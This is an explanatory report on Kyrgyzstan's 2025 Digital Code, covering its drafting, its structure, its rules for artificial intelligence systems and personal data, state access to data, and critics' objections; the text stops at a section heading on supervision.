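# Kyrgyzstan's Digital Code and its rules on artificial intelligence

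## What is the Digital Code, and how was it drafted and adopted?

The Digital Code of the Kyrgyz Republic (No. 178 of 31 July 2025) is Kyrgyzstan's main statute on data, digital services, telecommunications and information systems, and it includes a chapter on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since February 2026. In Kyrgyz law, a code is an act of parliament that sets out the rules for a whole field in one systematic text, as the Tax Code and the Labour Code do. This one covers the "digital environment", which the drafters understood as all relations concerning the processing of digital data, including over the internet.

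Before the Code, those rules were scattered across separate laws. *Цифровой кодекс* ("Digital Code"), a set of training slides on the adopted text from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), lists five laws that the Code brings together: the 1998 law on electric and postal communications, the 2008 law on personal information, the 2014 law on the biometric registration of citizens, and two 2017 laws, on electronic governance and on electronic signatures. There were also about a hundred by-laws.

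The slides use the word "consolidates", which is weaker than "repeals". The International Trade Administration's *Kyrgyzstan Country Commercial Guide*, a US government handbook for exporters, still lists the laws on electronic governance and electronic signatures among the country's key digital laws, alongside the Code. The government had planned for some overlap. It sent the draft to the Jogorku Kenesh, the Kyrgyz parliament, with two companion bills and an explanatory note, *Справка-обоснование к проекту Цифрового кодекса Кыргызской Республики*. Under those bills, older acts would continue to apply after the Code took effect, so far as they did not contradict it, until parliament had brought them into line.

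### The government's case for a code

The explanatory note also gives the fullest account of why the government wanted a code. It counts more than a hundred legal acts of different rank that touched on digital matters, and lists 21 problems. The underlying problem, it says, was that lawmakers had passed digital laws without regard to one another, so the rules conflicted. Many of the other problems were practical. State bodies kept data in incompatible formats and behind incompatible interfaces, and hardly anyone used the data to make decisions. State bodies also kept demanding paper because no rule allowed for purely digital dealings. Courts did not accept digital evidence. Digital signatures used commercial standards from Russia and Kazakhstan, which the government regarded as a form of dependence.

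Other complaints concerned outdated concepts, especially in the 2008 law on personal information. The law accepted consent only in writing or with an electronic signature, and gave people no way to withdraw consent or object to processing. It also recognised only legal entities as holders of personal data, so it did not cover individuals who processed other people's data.

Kyrgyzstan also had no law on artificial intelligence or big data. It had no regulatory sandbox either, which would let someone test an innovation while temporarily exempt from certain legal duties. The government argued that without a sandbox, such tests were in effect illegal.

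The ministry's note was written to argue for the code. Its general diagnosis has support from outside the ministry. *Legal issues of formation and development of digital law* (Semenov and Semenov, 2025), by two scholars at universities in Bishkek, also starts from gaps in the country's digital legislation. On personal data, the note stresses that 15 years had passed since the law's adoption but omits that parliament had amended it in 2017 and 2021, as the heading of the Kyrgyz Republic's *On personal data* (2008) records. The government's forecast of no negative effects of any kind (social, economic, legal, environmental or other) and no extra cost to the state budget is implausible for an act that provides for sectoral regulators, several registers and a national resource of spatial data.

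The government rejected the alternative of amending each law separately, mainly because it would take too long. More than a hundred acts would need revision, and new ones would have to be passed alongside them. The government argued that drafting, agreeing and passing a single law takes longer than a generation of technology lasts, so piecemeal reform would always lag behind and be unsystematic. According to the note, some new technologies also create relations so specific that none of the state's existing regulatory tools fit them. The government therefore concluded that codification was the "only possible" way forward.

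The argument only partly supports that conclusion. A single text does make it easier to keep later changes consistent. But more than five years passed between the order to write the Code and its entry into force, and parliament still had to deal with a mass of amendments, which made up one of the two companion bills. The president signed the law amending other acts in connection with the Code only on 3 July 2026, according to ICNL's *Information Bulletin No. 84* (2026), some five months after the Code took effect.

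### Who wrote it, and who was asked

A presidential decree of 18 December 2020, on urgent measures to bring digital technology into public administration, ordered that a draft Digital Code go to parliament as a single document with uniform rules.

People outside the state wrote much of the Digital Code. At a round table in early 2023, Tattu Mambetalieva, head of a public foundation called the Civil Initiative on Internet Policy, said that a team of specialists had written the draft together with the foundation and with support from international donors, and had submitted separate chapters for approval. The finished text was to go to the Ministry of Digital Development and be published once the ministry accepted it. 24.kg's *Work on Digital Code completed in Kyrgyzstan*, which reported her remarks, names neither the donors nor the sums. Another 24.kg report, *Digital Code not to regulate content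 in Kyrgyzstan*, describes Mambetalieva as the leading partner of an "international consortium" for digital legislation.

Mambetalieva gives a narrower and more concrete reason for the Code than the government does. The Social Fund, which handles pensions and social insurance, would not share its data with other agencies because it followed its own legislation, which conflicted with the acts that the digital ministry applied. She told a briefing covered by 24.kg that the team started on the Code so that state bodies could share data with one another. By her account, the Code's wider aims developed from that work.

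The ministry put the draft on the government's portal for public discussion on 3 August 2023. The team had by then planned to present the Code to 70 countries in New York on 11 April, so foreign officials may well have heard about it in detail before most Kyrgyz citizens could read it. Nine users of the portal commented. According to the Jogorku Kenesh note, officials considered all the comments, accepted some, and sent reasons for not accepting the rest to the users who had submitted them. The note does not describe the users' requests or specify which were accepted, but it offers summary tables "if necessary".

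Nine is very few for a text that was to replace the framework of a whole sector. The drafters also held round tables and briefings, and a long technical draft puts off most readers anywhere, so the low number does not prove that they worked in secret. But the portal was the formal consultation required by the law on normative acts, and it was a weak test of the draft among the people it would bind.

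Mambetalieva publicly addressed one worry more than once, assuring journalists that the Code would cover data and infrastructure but not content. 24.kg's *Digital Code does not affect work of media in Kyrgyzstan* also reports her assurance that it would not affect the work of the media. The government's own documents made this less clear. *Draft Digital Code submitted for public discussion in Kyrgyzstan* (Podolskaya, 2023) reported that the ministry wanted to "unify" traditional media with social networks and messenger channels as sources of information, and to review the activities of both on the principle of content neutrality. The draft's outline has no chapter on the media, which is consistent with Mambetalieva's assurance, but chapter 9 sets out grounds and procedures for restricting the distribution of digital records, and these can affect content even if that is not their purpose.

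### Adoption and entry into force

Parliament adopted the Code on 18 June 2025, more than 22 months after the draft went online. President Sadyr Japarov's press service announced the signing in early August and said the Code would take effect in six months, according to 24.kg's *President of Kyrgyzstan Sadyr Japarov signs Digital Code*. Sources differ on the signing date. The National Investment Agency, a state body, gives 31 July 2025 as the official date in *Personal Data* (2026), a guide it wrote with the firm Baker Tilly. The American commercial guide gives 4 August. Akchabar's *The President signed the Digital Code* (2025) and other outlets reported the news that day, so 4 August is most likely the date of the announcement.

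The same ambiguity affects the start date. The announcements gave no exact day. Six months from 31 July would end on 31 January 2026, but ICNL's *Информационный бюллетень N 74* (2025) puts the start of the related penalties in February. Most likely, the six months ran from official publication in early August, which would place the start in the first days of February.

The unofficial *Decree atlas*, a catalogue of Kyrgyz digital legislation, lists a separate law on the Code's enactment, No. 179, with the same date as the Code. Another law of 31 July added a chapter on digital offences to the Code on Offences. Under one of its articles, a service provider who refuses a document because it is digital, or because it is on paper, faces a fine of up to 5,000 som.

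### How the Code is built

The draft had two parts. The general part (chapters 1 to 9) covered the definitions, the principles, the legal roles, digital identification and the common rules on risk and liability. The special part applied these to personal data, spatial data, registers, digital services, digital signatures and archives, the shared state systems that deliver public services, telecommunications networks and, in chapter 23, AI systems. For many chapters, the explanatory note describes what the text should contain, so it is a better guide to the drafters' intentions than to the wording that parliament adopted.

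Across these parts runs a division into four levels, each with its own objects and aims. The two accounts of it differ.

| Level | Draft, in the Jogorku Kenesh note | Adopted Code, in the slides from ICNL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data, records and resources such as websites: keep them complete, current, and available or confidential as the case requires | Data and records |
| 2 | Services and ecosystems: secure access and quality, protect users | Digital resources, such as databases and registers |
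| 3 | Technological systems, such as data centres and networks: keep them safe, running and compatible | Digital services |
| 4 | Infrastructure: give owners of systems fair access to land and buildings | Digital ecosystems |

The apparently large change between 2023 and 2025 may only be a different way of counting. The slides split the draft's first two levels into four and leave the physical layers out of the numbering. The speaker's notes include the physical layers and describe how each level builds on the previous one. Data with descriptive metadata become a record. Systematically ordered records become a resource, and a resource with an internet address is a website. A service lets people use applications and systems to access or exchange records. Many services under common rules form an ecosystem, and all of it runs on machines that need physical space and electricity.

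The draft and the slides describe the central legal idea in almost the same words. The owner of a digital object has a "data right", analogous to property, to decide who gets access and on what terms. The drafters wanted this right to encourage people to invest in digital resources. "Access rights" limit the owner's control in the interest of the community. The law may restrict access to an object, as with personal data, or require it, as with telecommunications networks and state information resources, whose owners must give others access without discrimination.

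Both the draft and the adopted version also include sandboxes, called "special regulation". The draft allowed exemptions from duties under the Code for three years, with six months to decide whether to extend them or change the law permanently. In the adopted version, the president approves each regime, according to ICNL's slides.

More unusually, the drafters wanted the Code to apply according to who takes part, because they thought territorial borders suited cyberspace badly. They wanted online communities to adopt its provisions freely in their own rules, with the state using compulsion only in exceptional cases. It is very doubtful that foreign platforms will widely choose to adopt Kyrgyz norms, and the new chapter of fines suggests that the legislators did not rely on voluntary compliance within Kyrgyzstan.

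Where the Code conflicts with another act, the Code prevails. ICNL's slides trace this rule to Article 4 and present it as a curb on ministries that used to write rules as they pleased, since executive bodies may now issue by-laws only within limits that the Code expressly sets. The slides also say that the Code's norms bind without by-laws. This is true of the duties, but supervision requires a further step because the Code leaves the Cabinet of Ministers to designate the regulators.

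Three roles recur throughout the Code. The owner of digital records controls the records and decides how to process them. The data principal is the person to whom the data relate. A processor handles data on the owner's behalf and within limits the owner sets. When a company hires an outside firm to run its payroll, the company is the owner of the records, each employee is a data principal and the payroll firm is the processor. The roles depend on the relationship between the parties, so one party can hold several at once. For example, the payroll firm is an owner when it keeps files on its own staff.

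## What does the Code require of artificial intelligence systems?

Most duties in the AI chapter fall on the owner of an AI system, meaning the person or body that controls it. The owner must first assess how dangerous the system is.

The Jogorku Kenesh note describes the draft chapter, while ICNL's slides paraphrase the adopted version without giving article numbers for the AI rules. The slides are the better guide to the law in force, but a paraphrase may leave out conditions that would decide a dispute.

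Neither document gives the Code's definition of an AI system. The draft classed such systems as one kind of "digital technological system", alongside telecommunications networks, radio equipment and the state's own systems. A lender that scores borrowers with a simple points formula, for example, needs to know whether the formula counts as AI. The drafters tended to define things broadly (in the slides, even a paper card index is an information system), so the chapter may also cover simple statistical models.

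### Freedom first, then principles

Anyone may design, develop and use AI systems in Kyrgyzstan without restriction, unless the system belongs to a category the Code excepts. Chapter 20 of the draft gave the same freedom to digital technology in general, regardless of the owner's citizenship, the country of origin or the technology used. It allowed the law to regulate a particular kind of system only to prevent harm to people, property, the environment or security, or to keep systems interoperable.

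The justification in ICNL's slides is that no country yet has a time-tested way of regulating the use of AI, and all of them are experimenting. Developers therefore choose their own methods. They must, however, take account of widely used standards and accepted international practice, and follow seven design principles:

- risk reduction: keeping the possible harm from a system's use to a minimum
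- openness: making information about the system available
- explainability: being able to explain the decisions it produces
- controllability: being able to steer and check it
- accuracy: keeping errors few
- reliability: making it work stably and predictably
- digital resilience: protecting it against attacks and other threats

Principles this general are hard to follow and even harder to enforce. The Code therefore presumes that a developer who has met its specific requirements has also followed the principles. For example, a company accused of building an unexplainable system could point to the documentation it had prepared under the Code, without having to argue about what "explainable" means.

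The presumption works less well for ordinary systems. Nearly all the specific requirements apply to high-risk systems, so the owner of an ordinary one benefits from the presumption while having little to comply with. It is unclear from the slides whether a person harmed by an ordinary system could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the system was very inaccurate.

### The exceptions

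ICNL's slides list three categories of system to which the general freedom does not fully apply.

| Category | What puts a system in it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | An unacceptable risk of violating human rights and basic freedoms | Nobody may use it |
| High-risk | By the owner's own assessment, using AI raises the risk to a protected interest | Extra duties, from risk management to human control |
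| Limited transparency | The system interacts with people | People must learn that they are dealing with AI |

The ban is the least certain of these. The Jogorku Kenesh note mentions "restrictions" on AI systems but no prohibited class. Parliament may have added one later, or the ministry may have meant "restrictions" to include it. The slides give no example of a banned system. A developer who knows only that the risk must not be "unacceptable" has little guidance, whereas the EU's AI Act lists each practice it forbids.

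In the draft, the duty to disclose applied to users of AI systems and "other persons" as well as owners, so a shop that rents a chatbot from a foreign developer might have to tell customers about it. The categories can presumably overlap. For example, a chatbot that gives medical advice would have to identify itself as AI and could also be high-risk.

Most of the chapter's weight rests on the high-risk class. The owner decides whether the use of AI raises the risk to any of five interests:

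- people's life and health
- citizens' constitutional rights and freedoms
- public safety and order
- economic stability
- the environment

The word "raises" suggests a comparison with how people did the job before, and the owner makes that comparison. A hospital could argue that its diagnostic model lowers the risk to health, and so falls outside the class, because it misses fewer tumours than the hospital's doctors did. The word can also be read to cover any system capable of serious harm, however bad the old method was. This second reading fits the purpose of the rules better, because a model that beats doctors on average may still fail badly for some patients, and the extra duties exist to find out whether it does.

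### What owners of high-risk systems must do

The first duty is risk management. According to ICNL's slides, the risk management system has three elements: a list of risks, with the likelihood and possible scale of each; measures to reduce them; and a procedure for periodically checking whether the measures work and revising them in light of new data and incidents. The Code leaves the budget and number of staff to owners, who take into account the state of technology, the volume and nature of the data, the skills of their staff and the rights at stake.

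The owner must also document the system's architecture and operation, be able to explain the logic of its decisions, test it rigorously, protect it from unauthorised access, and build in ways for people to supervise it and intervene. The draft added requirements for the quality of the data these systems use. A system trained on incomplete or skewed records will reproduce their faults however well its engineers test the software.

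Owners must then publish information about their risk management and their test results as publicly accessible digital records. This may be the most useful duty, since it lets journalists, competitors and customers check an owner's claims without waiting for an inspector. But the Code also forbids any requirement that would endanger digital resilience, so an owner could cite that rule to withhold test results that show attackers where the system is weak. Withholding them would be reasonable for security holes but much less so for error rates.

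The Code most likely requires owners of high-risk systems to confirm that their systems meet the mandatory requirements, and leaves certification optional for everyone else. The Jogorku Kenesh note describes this duty on owners of high-risk systems. The slides have the heading "voluntary certification", but the sentence under it says only that the Code does not require certification "for most systems". The two documents can both be true because most systems are not high-risk, and confirming conformity need not involve a certificate from an outside body. In product law, manufacturers can often declare conformity themselves. It is still unclear whether the adopted text requires an outside check for any high-risk system.

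### What the Cabinet added

The AI chapter soon acquired a by-law. On 5 December 2025, 24.kg's *Cabinet approves requirements for safety and quality of AI systems* reported a resolution that set the first national requirements for assessing the safety of AI. The resolution, whose number the report omits, covers:

- the methodology for assessing how safe an AI system is
- risk management for high-risk systems
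- criteria for their transparency, explainability, controllability, accuracy, reliability and digital resilience
- the quality of the data they use
- their technical documentation

It binds all owners of AI systems, whatever their form of ownership or department, so ministries and state companies have the same duties as private firms. It was to take effect 15 days after the Code, shortly after the middle of February 2026.

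The resolution restricts how owners rate their systems in two ways. Owners must assess a system at all stages of its life cycle, not just before launch. A model that was harmless when it sorted customer emails may need a different rating once the company uses it to screen job applicants. Owners still rate their own systems, but their method must now meet the state's requirements.

If a system is rated high-risk, its owner must bring it into full compliance, set up risk management, and write and publish the technical documentation. 24.kg does not mention any body that would certify the result.

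### Associations and trials

The Cabinet approved requirements for a methodology, which is not the same as writing one. The Code expects the industry to do much of that work. It encourages owners of AI systems to form professional associations that supervise their members and advise them on method. According to ICNL's slides, each association must have six documents:

1. a code of professional ethics
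2. a methodology for assessing the danger of AI systems
3. a methodology for managing risk
4. methodologies for designing and developing AI systems
5. a methodology for managing digital data
6. requirements for a quality management system

For small companies, this could be the most practical part of the chapter, because few start-ups can afford to develop their own method for measuring threats to constitutional rights. A shared method would also make companies' ratings comparable. But an association's members would be writing the test that determines which of them have extra duties. The Cabinet's requirements limit how lenient that test can be, and the state keeps control over compliance with the basic principles.

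Owners who find the duties too heavy for an experiment can turn to special regulation. The slides list AI first among the technologies it is meant to help test, ahead of blockchain and quantum computing. Since most AI systems are already free of restrictions, an exemption would mainly interest owners of high-risk systems, or developers whose trial conflicts with another part of the Code.

The scope of an exemption is less clear. According to the Jogorku Kenesh note, special regulation lifts only duties under the Code itself, because the ministry said an experiment should not intrude on other fields of law without proper discussion. The slides refer more broadly to duties under "current legislation". The difference is large for a bank or a clinic, because many of the rules that a trial would need to be exempt from are in banking and health law. The draft also provided for the results of each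 experiment to be published as open data. If the adopted Code kept this provision, other developers could learn even from failed trials.

### When a machine decides

The rules on automated decisions apply regardless of how dangerous a system is. The draft placed them in chapter 8, in the general part of the Code, so they cover simple software as well as AI. The Code allows a decision without human involvement where the result of data processing creates, changes or ends a legal relationship. The data principal can demand that the automated decisions stop and that a person take part in reviewing them. Smart contracts, which are agreements written as program code that runs automatically when agreed events occur, must likewise include a procedure for settling disputes with a person involved.

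ICNL's slides advise suppliers to keep logs and record the grounds for each decision, so that a reviewer can find out what happened. The slides use the word "should", so this may be good practice rather than a duty under the Code.

The state's own plans for tax inspections will test the guarantee. The Cabinet has instructed the State Tax Service to introduce an AI system that analyses transactions and tax reports, identifies suspicious schemes and lists companies for inspection "without human involvement". Inspectors would "effectively become operators" of a system that decides whom to audit, according to 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan to introduce artificial intelligence in tax administration*.

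A company on that list that wanted a human review could probably claim to be a data principal, since the slides extend the term to legal entities. The tax service could reply that being on the list doesn't change any legal relationship until an official orders the inspection. If that argument succeeds, an agency could avoid the guarantee by having an official sign whatever the system proposes. Parliament's speaker, Marlen Mamataliev, has taken the opposite view in principle, saying that AI must not replace people in decision-making, according to *Жасалма интеллект чечим кабыл алууда адамды алмаштырбашы керек* (2026), a report by the state news agency Kabar.

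### A hypothetical example: the bank's scoring model

Suppose a bank in Bishkek trains a model on its own past loans and lets it approve or refuse consumer credit. Under the Code, the bank is the owner of the AI system because it controls the model. The bank is also the owner of the digital records, and each applicant is a data principal.

The bank starts with the five interests and can quickly rule out health, public safety and the environment. Economic stability might matter for a very large lender, whose model could make the same mistake on thousands of loans at once. Constitutional rights are harder to assess. If loan officers used to turn down women with gaps in their employment, the model may have learned to do the same. A careful bank would rate the model high-risk because it now applies that bias to every applicant, with no sympathetic officer to make an exception, though the bank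 could argue that it has only kept an old bias and has not raised any risk.

From then on, the bank lists the ways the model can go wrong, checks the loan records for gaps and skew, and documents the model. It also tests the model on different groups of applicants and gives named staff the power to override it. It confirms that the model meets the requirements and publishes the documentation and test results. When it retrains the model the following year, it assesses the danger again. If the bank had rated the model as ordinary, it would have had to do very little beyond the assessment.

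Suppose a model rejects a loan application, and the applicant demands that a person review the case. A loan officer reads the log, sees that the model counted two years of parental leave as unemployment, and reconsiders. The officer may still refuse the loan, because the applicant has a right only to a review.

Read literally, the rule would plainly cover a cut to an existing customer's credit limit but might not cover the refusal of a first loan. The bank's lawyers could argue that a refusal creates no legal relationship and so falls outside the rule. That result would be odd, though, because the guarantee would not apply in the situation where most people encounter an automated decision.

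### Can owners judge their own systems?

The chapter gives owners an incentive to rate their systems as safe, because a high-risk rating brings costs, paperwork and publicity, and an ordinary rating brings almost none. 24.kg lists the duty to publish only for systems that the owner has already rated high-risk, so the duty does not correct this. A careless owner can publish nothing and avoid the criticism that an honest owner's test results are exposed to, and outsiders may never learn that it made an assessment.

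The drafters reply that a young industry needs light rules. According to ICNL's slides, they started from the European approach and removed procedures and institutions that they thought would slow development. They wanted to avoid creating new state bodies and to give start-ups particular protection. This makes sense, because an owner usually knows its system better than an official would, and a country with few AI specialists might struggle to staff an inspectorate.

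But the reply is a better argument for light duties than for leaving owners' ratings unchecked. The state could keep every duty as it is and still ask owners to file a one-page assessment when they conclude that a system is ordinary. This would take a start-up an afternoon, and a regulator could then check a sample of the assessments. The argument that the industry is small also doesn't apply to state bodies. If the tax service rates its own audit system as ordinary, the companies on the audit list bear the consequences.

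Self-assessment would be less of a worry with a strong supervisor, but supervision is weak. 24.kg's *Kyrgyzstan introduces liability for violation of personal data processing rules* lists fines for offences such as illegal transfers of personal data abroad, but not for a false danger rating. A bank could therefore be fined for misusing applicants' data to train its model without anyone checking the danger rating it gave that model. The government has also set up a National Council for AI Development, but the tasks listed in 24.kg's *National Council for AI Development to be established in Kyrgyzstan* are mainly promotional, such as developing projects and building up research and education. The council has a general brief to ensure that AI is safe, but this does not amount to a power to inspect.

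The institutions were also changing as the rules took effect. A decree of 30 April 2026 abolished the digital ministry and moved its functions to the Presidential Administration, according to *Decree atlas*, which lists the national AI strategy as still unsigned in May. It is unclear how many owners have assessed their systems since February 2026, or whether any have formed an association.

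## How are personal data protected, and what may the state do with them?

On 8 February 2026, six months after its official publication, the Code fully replaced the 2008 law on personal information. The date comes from ICNL's *Kyrgyzstan* (2025), a guide to data law for civil society organisations. Personal data are any data that identify a person directly or indirectly, such as a name, a phone number, bank details or a diagnosis. The draft exempted people who handle data purely for personal or family reasons, so the rules would not cover a private address book.

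### Grounds for processing

An owner of digital records needs a lawful ground to process personal data. The National Investment Agency's guide, *Personal Data*, lists the grounds that do not depend on consent:

- performing a contract with the data principal, or preparing one at that person's initiative
- meeting a legal obligation
- protecting someone's vital interests
- carrying out public or socially useful tasks, such as humanitarian or environmental work
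- pursuing the legitimate interests of the owner or a third party, provided this does not violate the data principal's rights

If none of these applies, the owner needs consent. Consent must be voluntary, specific and informed, and it covers only the purposes the person agreed to. For example, a shop that delivers a fridge can use the customer's address without consent because it needs it to perform the contract. To sell that address to a furniture maker, the shop will almost certainly need the customer's consent.

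Stricter rules apply to special categories of data. Dzhusupov (2026), in *Data Access and Control in Young States*, a policy brief for the OSCE Academy in Bishkek, lists these as race and ethnicity, political, religious and philosophical views, biometric and genetic data, health, gender and sexual orientation. Processing them requires explicit consent. There must be exceptions, at least for the state, because Article 48(3) provides for the processing of citizens' facial images, the fingerprints of both hands and handwritten signatures in terms that leave little room for refusal.

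The drafters themselves had misgivings about biometrics. According to the Jogorku Kenesh note, no law clearly stopped state bodies from making services conditional on biometric data, and people who refuse to provide it need guarantees against discrimination. Mambetalieva told a briefing that the Code should encourage other ways of identifying people, according to AKIpress' *We chased fashion without knowing how it is dangerous*. ICNL's slides list several, including personal numbers, cloud identification and signature keys, and describe three levels of trust that match the identifier to the risk of the transaction. It is unclear whether the adopted text bans state bodies from requiring biometric data for services, as proposed in the note. People whose biometric data the state misuses appear to be limited to general complaints and lawsuits, according to Nationality for All, an organisation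 that works on statelessness.

### What changed from the 2008 law

The old law only partly met international standards, as Maralbaeva (2025) concluded in a study of Kyrgyz data legislation. The main differences are these:

| Matter | 2008 law | Digital Code |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Organisations had to register with the state before processing personal data | No registration |
| Objection | No right to object, according to the drafters | Rights to object to processing and to restrict it |
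| Sensitive data | Race, ethnicity, nationality, political views, beliefs, health, sexual orientation | Also biometric and genetic data |
| Transfers abroad | To countries with adequate protection; otherwise with consent, in the person's interests, or if the data were already public | With consent, under a treaty or on other legal grounds |
| Combining data sets | No automated processing of merged sets collected for different purposes | No such ban among the principles that Dzhusupov lists |

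The Digital Code changes the rules on consent less than its drafters' complaints about signatures and withdrawal suggested. According to ICNL's guide, by 2025 organisations could already record consent through a ticked box, and people could withdraw it at any time without giving a reason.

If the Code did drop the ban on combining data sets, that change matters far more. Under the old rule, an organisation that ran a women's health project and a youth project could not merge the two databases and analyse them automatically without a legal basis and informed consent. The Code still limits processing to its stated purpose, which should prevent some of these mergers. But it also permits large data sets "without restrictions", in the words of the slides, and creates a shared data space for the whole state.

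Transferring personal data abroad was difficult in practice under the old law. The State Agency for Personal Data Protection had not published its list of countries with adequate protection by September 2025, and even a Google Forms sign-up sheet counted as a transfer. ICNL therefore advised organisations to always ask for consent. Consent remains a safe basis under the Code, while the scope of the "other grounds" will depend on other legislation.

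The Code also requires protection by design, which means that owners must consider users' interests and the whole life cycle of the data while designing a system. For example, before launching a booking app, a clinic would decide how long the app keeps patients' notes. Owners must also record their operations with personal data and train their staff. An organisation with more than ten employees must appoint someone responsible for processing.

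### The rights of data principals

Data principals can ask what an owner does with their data, see the data, and have errors corrected and gaps filled. They can also take their records to another service (portability), demand deletion, and object to processing. They can ask the owner to restrict processing, for example while a record's accuracy is in dispute.

The draft put the rights to information, access, correction and portability in its general chapter on data, and the rights to deletion, objection and restriction in the chapter on personal data. A company, as a data principal, could therefore probably use the rights in the general chapter but not those in the personal data chapter. The draft also provided for an exhaustive list of grounds for limiting the general rights, which would prevent a ministry from adding others in a by-law.

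### Reporting an incident

Owners of records and providers of digital services must notify the regulator of incidents that harm digital resilience or the rights of data principals within 72 hours of discovery. A processor must notify the owner within 48 hours of discovery. ICNL's slides do not specify whose discovery starts the owner's 72-hour period, but it is most likely the owner's own, since an owner cannot report an incident it does not know about.

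Suppose a payroll firm finds that someone has copied its client's staff files, and everyone waits as long as the Code allows:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | The payroll firm discovers the leak and its 48 hours begin |
| Wednesday, 9:00 | The firm tells the employer, whose 72 hours begin |
| Saturday, 9:00 | The employer tells the regulator |

The longest delay is therefore 120 hours, or five days. If both time limits ran from the first discovery, the regulator would hear by Thursday morning, and the employer would have only a day to prepare the report. On either reading, neither time limit starts until someone notices the leak, even if that takes a year.

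The report must describe the incident and its scale, the response, the actual and possible consequences, and whom to contact. The owner must update it as new facts emerge. A late report needs an explanation and may lead to a penalty. The slides do not include a duty to warn the people whose data leaked, although they would need to change a password or block a card.

### De-identification

De-identification removes whatever links data to a particular person, directly or indirectly. Afterwards, anyone who holds the data can process them without consent and need not keep them confidential. According to the slides, the idea comes from Japan and is meant for statistics, opinion surveys, medical research and other science. Deleting names is often not enough. If a hospital's file still shows that a patient is 43, lives in a certain village and has a rare disease, the neighbours will know who it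 is.

ICNL's slides are inconsistent about whether data principals keep their rights after their data are de-identified. They keep all their rights according to the slide on big data, but lose them according to the slide on legal foundations. Neither slide cites an article. A third slide could reconcile the two, since it says that a person who wants to assert rights over de-identified data must prove that the data are theirs.

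The most plausible reading is that the rights lapse in practice once the data are no longer linked to a person, and return if that person can restore the link. This makes legal sense, since data that someone can still trace to a person were never fully de-identified. But it is hard on the individual, because the patient in the village would have to find out that the file exists, obtain it and prove that it describes them, while the hospital knows how it made the file.

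### What the state may do without consent

State bodies do not need consent to process personal data for public services, because their legal ground is the exercise of public powers. But the Code forbids them to process more data than the task requires or to ask people for data that the state already holds.

The digital resources of participants in the national digital ecosystem form a common data space. A registered participant can connect to Tunduk, the state's data exchange system, by filing a request in a shared catalogue and meeting the technical requirements. When a mother applies for a child benefit, the agency could take the birth record from one register and her income from another, so she would not have to collect any certificates.

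Data in the common space are open by default, and only a law can restrict their processing. Personal data and legally protected secrets have special guarantees, but the slides do not describe them. Metadata must identify the owner, the data principal and the purpose of processing. Each system owner must also log its actions and be able to prove that they were lawful. If state bodies keep these logs honestly, an inspector could find out which official opened the mother's file and why.

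People can complain about a state service to the ecosystem's regulator, which has three working days to notify the providers involved and 14 to consider the complaint. The regulator can issue binding orders, and the provider then has five working days to fix the problem. The national security body's services are outside the ecosystem, so this procedure presumably does not cover them, but that exclusion does not by itself exempt the body from the rest of the Code.

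### Is a court order needed?

Article 130 protects the secrecy of digital correspondence and phone calls. As Dzhusupov describes it, only the sender and the recipient have access, along with the service provider where technically necessary. Anyone else needs a court order limited to a particular case and a fixed period, which rules out mass interception.

Several law enforcement departments read Article 130 differently. They argue that a special law giving them access to secret data is enough, because the article allows access "exclusively in accordance with statutory law". Dzhusupov replies that the individual court procedure still applies. The Code's priority over other acts supports Dzhusupov, but the departments can answer that the Code and the special law do not conflict if Article 130 itself refers to other statutes.

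The draft devoted a separate chapter to how owners of technological systems, such as telecoms operators, deal with state bodies, especially law enforcement. The Jogorku Kenesh note gives the chapter's purpose but not the conditions for handing over data. The court-order rule in Article 130 also does not appear to cover records that state bodies already hold and exchange through Tunduk. The main limits on holding and exchanging those records are the principles of purpose and proportionality, which officials apply before any judge does.

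Other laws widen the state's access to personal data. The law on national security agencies allows video and audio surveillance without a prior court decision and, according to Dzhusupov, has no rules on how the agencies request, collect or store personal data. The police may create databases but must follow the legislation on personal information and electronic governance. The banking law gives the financial intelligence service and the tax authorities, among others, access to bank secrets without the customer's consent.

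Article 190 of the Criminal Code punishes the illegal collection, storage, use or disclosure of information about someone's private life. The penalty is a fine of roughly €2,500 to €6,200, community service or up to a year of correctional labour.

### Objections to the Code

The most detailed criticism is a brief by Dzhusupov, who warns of a "data dictatorship", meaning a state that collects so much sensitive data that it gains disproportionate power over individuals. Dzhusupov still finds the Code's framework coherent and conceptually sound, and thinks Article 130 strengthens privacy. The objections concern how the state will use the framework.

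The grounds for processing personal data without consent are broad, and public services have their own regime. The main concern is that officials may interpret both in the state's favour. To limit this, the Code bans excessive processing and requires each request for data to be justified. These are real limits on paper, but citizens cannot challenge requests they never learn about, so the protection depends on inspectors checking the logs.

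Dzhusupov also finds the enforcement mechanisms too thin and wants good by-laws to fill them out. The drafters, however, deliberately restricted by-laws to limit the ministries' discretion. Both concerns are reasonable, and detailed enforcement rules would not have to restore the ministries' old freedom if the Code itself set the limits.

Another warning is that putting so much data in one place would make a single breach catastrophic. ICNL's slides describe the ecosystem as modular and distributed, so that a local incident does not bring all of it down. This design protects against collapse better than against misuse, because separate databases offer little protection against an official, or a thief with an official's password, who can query many of them through one system.

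Article 185(1) requires owners of mobile devices to register them in a state system. Dzhusupov notes that the state security service founded the company that runs the registration. This objection applies to the Code itself, and the drafters' assurances about proportionality do not resolve it, because the duty to register covers every device that uses a Kyrgyz operator's network.

Dzhusupov's most practical proposal is a public register of the types of data each state body holds. The state has already done part of the work, since participants in the ecosystem must register their metadata in the shared catalogue, but only participants can access that catalogue.

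### Objections to other laws and practices

Much of the brief concerns measures outside the Code. In 2018, banks resisted a demand from the financial intelligence service for information on all customer accounts. A 2023 law gave tax inspectors easier access to the accounts of companies and entrepreneurs, but still required a court order for those of private individuals. A 2024 proposal to give customs officers banking data failed. In 2025, the Cabinet proposed a bill requiring banks to automatically report all personal transfers above a threshold, but its drafters dropped the idea after criticism.

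On 2 October 2024 the Constitutional Court upheld the tax authorities' mass collection of transaction data, including data on private individuals, because it considered the data necessary for tax administration. Dzhusupov, who has worked in fintech, banking and related law for nearly 20 years, calls this a fundamental error and argues that an agency should open a case before it asks for the data. Banks have commercial reasons to guard their customers' secrets, but the argument does not depend on those reasons.

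The brief also points to state control of two of the three mobile operators and to a state monopoly over internet service. It overstates the monopoly, because the news report it cites describes only a temporary one on international traffic, though that is still important for surveillance.

Some civil society criticism predates the Code's adoption. Access Now and Freedom for Eurasia (2024) assessed Kyrgyzstan against treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in their October 2024 submission to the United Nations' review of the country's human rights record. Some complaints concern a separate statute, the 2021 law on false information, which lets officials demand the removal of online content within 24 hours.

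### Who supervises

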